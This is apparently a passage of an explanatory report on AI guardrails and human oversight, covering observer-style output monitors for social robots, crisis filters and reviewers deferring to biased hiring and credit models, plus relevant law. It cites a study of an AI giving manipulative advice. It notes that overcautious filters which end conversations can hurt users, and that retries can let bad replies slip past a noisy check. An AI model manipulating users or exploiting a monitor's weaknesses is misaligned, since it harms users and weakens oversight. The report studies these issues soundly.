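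For example, a rule might require empathy whenever a user is frustrated. In the paper's illustration, the user's estimated frustration is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is high enough to activate the rule. The reply must then have an empathy score of at least 0.50. The deviation is 0.50 minus the draft's score, and the observer accepts the draft if the deviation is no larger than the tolerance.

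| Empathy score of the draft | Deviation | With a tolerance of 0.05 | With a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.03 | Accepted, with advice to show more empathy | Rejected |
| 0.21 | 0.29 | Rejected | Rejected |

The tolerance lets designers enforce a ban on harmful content strictly and a preference about style loosely. In the example, the empathy score is exact, but a real score would be noisy, so each new draft would be another chance for an unsuitable reply to pass, as with any check that allows retries.

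### What the framework can't guarantee

Ramnauth and colleagues write that the framework "does not provide absolute formal guarantees". The observer only estimates the state, and its rules only approximate social norms. If that estimate is wrong about how a user feels, the observer may fail without anyone noticing. Ramnauth had said in the 2025 research statement that the framework "enabled behavioral guarantees" in several deployments, but the later, more modest description fits the evidence better.

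The comparison with robotics is weakest here because no instrument measures how close someone is to despair, and a single phone call can change how close they are. A robot arm can measure its distance from a hot stove to within millimetres, and physics limits how far it can move in a second.

The paper also proposes a lookahead, which the deployments didn't include. Suppose a user writes, "I don't think anyone would care if I disappeared", and the base model suggests getting some rest. The suggestion is polite and contains nothing a filter would forbid. Before the suggestion is sent, a second model could generate several ways the user might respond. If many of them lead to a crisis, the observer would reject the suggestion and start a crisis procedure instead. The lookahead addresses a weakness of checking only the next step, but it relies on a model's guesses about what a person in distress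 would say.

### Three deployments

Ramnauth and colleagues used the observer for small talk, for training autistic adults at home and for calming upset children at school. The table summarises the results of the first two uses.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk by text | 3 volunteers, 50 conversations | The same volunteers using ChatGPT-3.5 without the observer | With the observer, replies were shorter, less specific and more coherent |
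| Small talk with a robot | 25 people, three conversations with each version | The same people without the observer | 23 praised the replies with the observer, and 21 criticised those without it |
| Videos of the robot | 100 online raters | Paired videos with and without the observer | The observer version scored 1.0 to 1.8 points higher on ten-point scales |
| Training at home | 25 autistic adults, for about a week | Each person's own first session | Participants started 34% of conversations in the first session and 64% in the last |

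The small-talk studies give good evidence that the observer improved the conversations, since the same people tried both versions. The raters found the robot more natural, responsive, casual and human-like. The studies did not measure harm, and improving these ratings could even increase some risks. One participant said the robot "engaged in small talk better than most of my friends would", and the woman in the opening example might have said the same about her chatbot.

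The observer also enforced its rules loosely. Of 250 replies in the text study, it let 106 through with advice for next time and forced the model to rewrite only 14. To keep the conversation moving, it decided at random whether to demand some rewrites. Random enforcement is sensible for small talk but unsuitable for a rule about self-harm.

### Training at home

*A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2025) used the observer in a home study of 25 adults with autism spectrum disorder (ASD). A small tabletop robot practised small talk with participants in their homes during a daily period that they chose, and gave feedback after each conversation. It recorded 2,114 conversations in total. Participants made eye contact in 24% of turns in the first session and 51% in the last.

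The study had no control group, so some or all of these gains could come from participants growing used to the robot. Ramnauth and colleagues accept this and make no strong claim that the training works. They also didn't test whether the gains lasted or whether participants spoke more easily with other people, although several families said they did.

The observer rejected 65% of the first drafts from the base model, GPT-3.5, mostly because they were too long or too specific. It sent back 21% of all replies for a second rewrite, often because the first correction had made the draft incoherent or too short. Only 1% needed a third. The observer was therefore effective at making replies satisfy its own rules, but its corrections also introduced some of the faults it later had to fix.

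Those rules missed some problems that mattered to the participants. When one man mentioned feeding his cat, Cheddar, the robot started asking about cheese. His mother said he often got confused, and sometimes frustrated, when the robot misunderstood him. Eight other participants had similar difficulties. A question about cheese is short, pleasant and easy to understand, so it could easily pass a check on style.

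The system also relied on speech recognition trained mostly on people without autism. Irregular pauses and unusual intonation sometimes caused it to mishear participants or miss what they said. The estimate of the state was therefore probably least reliable for participants whose speech differed most from the training data. No rule about replies can correct for that.

Some participants went beyond small talk and told the robot about bullying at work or the death of a relative. Ramnauth and colleagues don't report how it replied, though its replies matter most for judging harm. The observer's rules favoured brief, pleasant and general remarks, and in 12% of sessions the robot advised the participant to be more positive. That may be good advice for chatting with a colleague, but it could hurt someone who has just mentioned a bereavement. The tone check might also penalise a kind reply, because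 condolences contain many negative words.

Some participants valued the robot as company. One, who described an isolating life in which few people asked how the day had gone, enjoyed talking to it over breakfast. Five parents said it had helped them raise difficult subjects with their son or daughter. A safeguard that ended every personal conversation would have removed these benefits. A week is too short to show whether anyone would come to depend on the robot.

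The study was also too small to measure rare harms well. If one conversation in 10,000 did serious damage, a sample of 2,114 conversations would have an 81% chance of including no such case. At that rate, a service that held a million conversations a day would do serious damage in about 100 of them.

Perhaps the most useful safeguard in the home was that the robot skipped a planned session if the camera detected two or more people and the microphone picked up a live conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues conclude that doing nothing was often the most important safety behaviour. Filters on a chatbot's text can't provide this safeguard, because they act only after the chatbot has started to answer.

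### Calming children at school

In the third deployment, a robot spent a month in the room where a public elementary school sends children who are overwhelmed. It could offer small talk, breathing exercises, drawing or storytelling. One observer supervised each activity, and another decided when to start, stop or change activities. The designers prepared most of the content in advance, so the observers mainly controlled timing. They looked for signs such as long silences, repeated refusals or fixation on one subject.

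According to Ramnauth and colleagues, a full and accurate answer can make things worse for a very upset child, who may need fewer questions, shorter sentences or silence. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt a child, which most conversational systems would treat as a fault. Each additional check also took computing time, and the delay could make the robot seem dismissive to the child.

The aim was to help children recover sooner and miss less class time. The 2026 paper describes the design and the lessons learned from it, but the results are in an earlier conference paper. The 2026 paper therefore shows that a school can run such a system for a month, but gives no evidence that the children calmed down faster or that the observers prevented any harm.

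### What carries over to commercial chatbots

None of these studies tested a commercial chatbot or companion app. The home robot talked about light subjects for 8 to 12 rounds at a time, within a daily limit of three hours, and users could reach the researchers by phone. Someone who confides in a general chatbot may have none of these protections. An observer that keeps small talk brief might help that person very little.

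A provider could use a variant of the paired test to check whether its safeguards weaken in long conversations. It would place the same message about suicide at the start of some conversations and after a hundred ordinary messages in others, and have clinicians judge the replies without knowing where the message had appeared. If 95% of the early replies and 85% of the late ones were safe, about 140 conversations of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

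Such a test would still measure only replies. To learn whether the woman in the opening example is better or worse off, someone would have to ask her about her sleep, her sister and her friends, and compare her with similar people who used a different version or none. A provider that looked only at her satisfaction and the hours she spent writing might conclude that the product was helping her.

### When the safeguard itself does harm

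A blocked message or a scripted referral can hurt someone who is asking for help, even though many people would want a support chatbot to stop and give a crisis number at the first sign of danger. For example, a woman who has spent an hour writing about her mother's death may mention that she sometimes wishes she had gone too. If the chatbot answers with a standard paragraph and ends the conversation, she may conclude that such feelings are unacceptable and hide them next time, perhaps from her doctor as well.

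Long conversations make this more likely. Suppose a crisis filter wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 60 messages is

1 − 0.995<sup>60</sup> ≈ 26%.

The rate may well be higher for grieving people, because many of their messages mention death. Children face a similar problem when a filter treats a painful subject as forbidden, as Niknazar and colleagues' school guard does with divorce.

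The case for interrupting is strong when someone is in immediate danger. A chatbot can't visit them or call a neighbour, and a few more minutes of sympathetic conversation could be fatal. A service could reasonably accept many false alarms to reach that person. This justifies offering human help, but it doesn't necessarily justify ending the conversation. The chatbot could ask directly whether the person is in danger, give them a number to call for help and keep talking with them while they decide whether to call.

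This also affects the choice of fallback in the Grounded Observer. Designers approve the fallback in advance, so it will satisfy their rules, but it is the reply least adapted to the person who receives it. The system also uses it when it is least able to interpret the conversation.

A trial could test whether staying in the conversation works better. A service could randomly assign flagged users to a referral that ends the conversation or one that leaves it open, and record how many contact a person who can help. If 20% made contact in one group and 25% in the other, the trial would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need clinicians on call throughout and a way to check on people who stopped replying.

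## Human review, audits and legal responsibility

When automated checks leave a case in doubt, the last layer is usually a human reviewer. Like any other layer, a reviewer can miss an error by accepting a wrong recommendation or raise a false alarm by overturning a correct one.

### What a reviewer does to the error rate

Suppose the lender's model recommends a decision on 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. A loan officer reads every file but accepts 90% of the wrong recommendations. Ninety errors remain, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9%. At four minutes a file, the review takes about 67 hours, or nearly seven hours for each corrected error.

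Even this assumes that the officer never overturns a correct recommendation. If *e* is the model's error rate, *a* the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer accepts and *o* the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns, then

final error rate = *ea* + (1 − *e*)*o*.

| Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors per 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90 |
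| 90% | 2% | 108 |
| 50% | 2% | 68 |
| 50% | 10% | 140 |

In the second and fourth rows, the lender would make fewer errors without the officer. Most of the model's recommendations are correct, so general suspicion of it doesn't help much, and the officer has to be able to tell which recommendations are wrong.

Amer and colleagues say that an overseer needs enough information, time and authority to question or refuse what a system does. The evidence on joint miss rates suggests that the overseer's errors should also differ from the model's.

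### Reviewers who follow a biased model

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people from an online panel to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Four candidates were qualified, of whom two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Names and club memberships indicated race.

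The researchers simulated the AI recommendations so they could set the level of bias. With moderate bias, the recommendations matched the preferences of real models. With severe bias, they included both qualified candidates from one group and neither from the other. The analysis covers 1,526 scenarios, excluding those in which someone picked the unqualified candidate, so every remaining choice favours one group by two to one. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

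| AI recommendations | Choices with a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 48.8% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75.0% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 90.4% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25.0% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9.3% |

The moderately biased recommendations favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, so participants reproduced that bias almost exactly. When the recommendations were severely biased towards white candidates, each qualified white candidate had about a 95% chance of selection and each of the others about 55%. The ratio of these rates, 0.58, would fall well below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Without recommendations, everyone's chance was about 75%.

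A low opinion of the AI gave participants little protection against its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of white candidates when the AI was severely biased against them.

Wilson and colleagues had matched the four candidates for quality, so following a recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. The experiment is strong evidence that reviewers may not remove a bias between equally good candidates. It doesn't show that they would accept a clearly worse candidate, or that professional recruiters would follow recommendations as readily.

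### Professionals who override it

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well at sums or repaid a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told users of the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

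The professionals followed both systems to the same limited extent. Even when the system graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The generic system still changed the outcome. People deciding alone favoured women, while those using the generic system favoured men. With the fair system, the gender gap disappeared but a preference based on nationality remained.

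Frequent overrides therefore don't show that a reviewer is correcting bias. Most participants would have earned more by following either system. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a similar laboratory result, in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which more exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. Authority to overrule a model is useful mainly when the reviewer has information the model lacks.

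### When review improves decisions

Reviewers do better when they can check a recommendation quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) examines debt cases in Los Angeles that the collector wins because the debtor never responds. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a sample, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment.

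Sixty-six law students then received 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that judged each requirement and quoted the supporting passages. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about 26% faster than the others. On whether the collector had sued in time, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant alone 87% and students with the assistant 88%. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students avoided.

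There is little evidence on the worst defects, because only 11 reviews in each group involved a case that the court should have rejected outright. Unaided students rejected the case in eight of those reviews, and assisted students did so in nine.

A loan officer could check a quoted income figure in the same way, but could not tell from the file whether the remark about the Korean church had influenced the model.

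Kaya and Bogers (2026) found in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that real recruiters also moderated a model's bias. The study covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, a Danish job portal where Kaya works. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 candidates, and the recruiter could look through them or go straight to a manual search. The search results hid names and photographs. Kaya and Bogers divided women's selection rate by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates.

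| Candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| People contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| People contacted by recruiters who checked them | 0.85 |

Recruiters decided when to check the recommendations, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may come from the kinds of job involved. A comparison within the jobs they checked is more reliable. In those jobs, the ratio was 0.71 for the model's top candidates and 0.85 for the people recruiters contacted. Both figures use every available CV as the baseline, so they don't show whether equally qualified men and women had equal chances.

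These recruiters had far more candidates to choose from than someone approving a finished list. They viewed an average of 106 CVs per job and could search for people the model had not recommended. The ratio was 0.79 among candidates they contacted from the model's list and 0.88 among those they found by searching after they had checked the recommendations.

### Changing the procedure

Making people explain their decisions can reduce their deference to AI. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 129 students who received eight AI suggestions on their own writing. Half the suggestions contained deliberate flaws, such as an invented theory. Students who had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They also accepted slightly more of the sound ones, 86% compared with 81%,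 so they were better at telling the two apart.

Requiring written reasons might still not be enough at the lender. If loan officers accepted recommendations at the same rates as the students, and 100 in 1,000 recommendations were wrong, written reasons would reduce the final errors from 236 to 167, but the model alone would make only 100. Loan officers would probably reject fewer correct recommendations than the students did. Still, a procedure that helps when half the advice is bad needs another test where most of the advice is good.

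Requiring people to put more effort into checking an AI doesn't always help. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), warnings during a conversation reduced compliance with an AI's manipulative advice from 72% to 54%. When the warning also forced users to reflect, compliance was 63%, which was not clearly different from having no warning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer AI errors when a correction took more work. A lender that requires a memo to override the model but only a click to accept its recommendation is therefore encouraging acceptance. Tao and colleagues avoided this by requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding.

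A lender can measure how often its reviewers accept wrong recommendations by mixing files with known errors into their work, as long as no real applicant receives the result. If a reviewer accepts 45 of 50 wrong recommendations, their true acceptance rate is probably between 78% and 97%.

Someone other than the person reviewing individual cases has to compare approval rates between groups. The hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides the work among a manager who assesses individual applicants, a technician who monitors group-level measures and a compliance officer who investigates reported problems.

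### What the law requires

Legal rules may require a mechanism, a test or a result. A deployer can satisfy one kind of rule and still break another.

| Rule | Main requirement | Are guardrails a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A mechanism for human oversight | They help show compliance with the act, but other laws still prohibit discrimination |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | A yearly bias test with published results | No |
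| Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed | Reasonable care, with risk management and impact assessments | Partly, through a presumption of reasonable care |
| US employment law on disparate impact | A result, unless the employer can justify the practice | Not by themselves |
| US federal credit rule since July 2026 | No disparate treatment, including through deliberate proxies | Not by themselves, but they may be evidence about intent |

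The EU AI Act classes most systems for recruiting people or scoring their credit as high-risk. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), Article 14 requires that people can understand a system's limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone to do this. The Act also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but it sets no limit on how often reviewers may accept wrong recommendations.

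These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for hiring and credit systems. The amendments also broaden the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), which could help a lender that needs to know applicants' ethnicity to compare approval rates.

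European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and a person's token approval may not avoid that restriction. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

New York City's law requires employers to have an automated hiring tool independently audited no more than a year before they use it. The auditor compares selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The law doesn't set a ratio between groups' rates at which a tool fails, and the audit need not cover disability or age. The city's rules cover only tools that largely determine a decision, so an employer can conclude that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters make the final decision.

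Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because employers judge for themselves whether their tools fall under it. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

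Colorado's 2024 act gave safeguards more legal weight. A deployer that followed its requirements, including an impact assessment and a chance to appeal to a person, would be presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state rebutted the presumption. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. Its content was still in dispute, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on that presumption.

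Under US federal employment law, once applicants show that a practice has a disparate impact, the employer must prove that it is related to the job and a business necessity. Even then, the applicants can win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative. Later human review may not make up for a biased screen. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result did not excuse a test that had disproportionately eliminated Black candidates earlier in the process.

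An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. Neither the order nor the EEOC's vote to drop the four-fifths rule stops applicants from suing. In credit, where the effects test is gone, a lender's main federal risk is now disparate treatment.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns who is liable when an employer uses another company's screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40 with a disability, alleges that Workday's tools helped reject more than 100 of his applications. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, but under the agency theory, vendors could be liable as well as their customers.

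### Whether safeguards discharge responsibility

Amer and colleagues argue that neither a guardrail nor an approval step relieves anyone of responsibility. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A guardrail enforces a policy that someone chose. Perfect enforcement doesn't show that the policy is a good one.
2. Blocking has consequences too. A filter that withholds a warning or a remedy can cause harm, so a stricter filter isn't automatically safer.
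3. A person can approve every action without thinking about its purpose. The approval doesn't show that anyone exercised judgment.
4. People therefore still have to justify the policy, examine its effects and correct it.

They apply this equally to a company that promises perfect guardrails and to one that cites the impossibility theorem to excuse its failures. They don't expect anyone to recheck every computation. People can delegate responsibly if they understand why they rely on a system, where that reliance stops being justified and when to reconsider it.

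The institution has to give human reviewers the time and information they need to exercise judgment. If a lender gives an officer four minutes per file and no information about the model's errors, it would be unfair to blame the officer for a bad refusal. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

A deployer could reply that documented safeguards are the best standard to judge it by. Every method of selection makes mistakes, including human judgment, and some definitions of fairness can't all be met at once. A lender can't predict which measure a critic will choose, but it can check whether it tested its model, trained its officers and investigated complaints. Punishing every bad outcome might also discourage lenders from using tools that reduce errors, or from collecting statistics that could later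 be used against them.

This reply is persuasive about blame, because a lender that took reasonable care deserves different treatment from one that took none, and a court needs records to tell them apart. But the records have to show both that the safeguards existed and what they did. Amer and colleagues say a deployer should state which policy it enforces, which cases the policy covers, how well the system performs, what it wrongly excludes and who can change it. Such records can also count against the deployer. For example, a log showing that an officer accepted 1,000 recommendations at 20 seconds each is good evidence that nobody reviewed them.

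The reply is weaker when the question is how to repair the harm. If the model refused the van loan because of the remark about the church, careful documentation doesn't get the applicant her van. A regulator could reasonably decide not to fine the lender but still require it to reconsider her application, look for similar refusals and change the system that made them.
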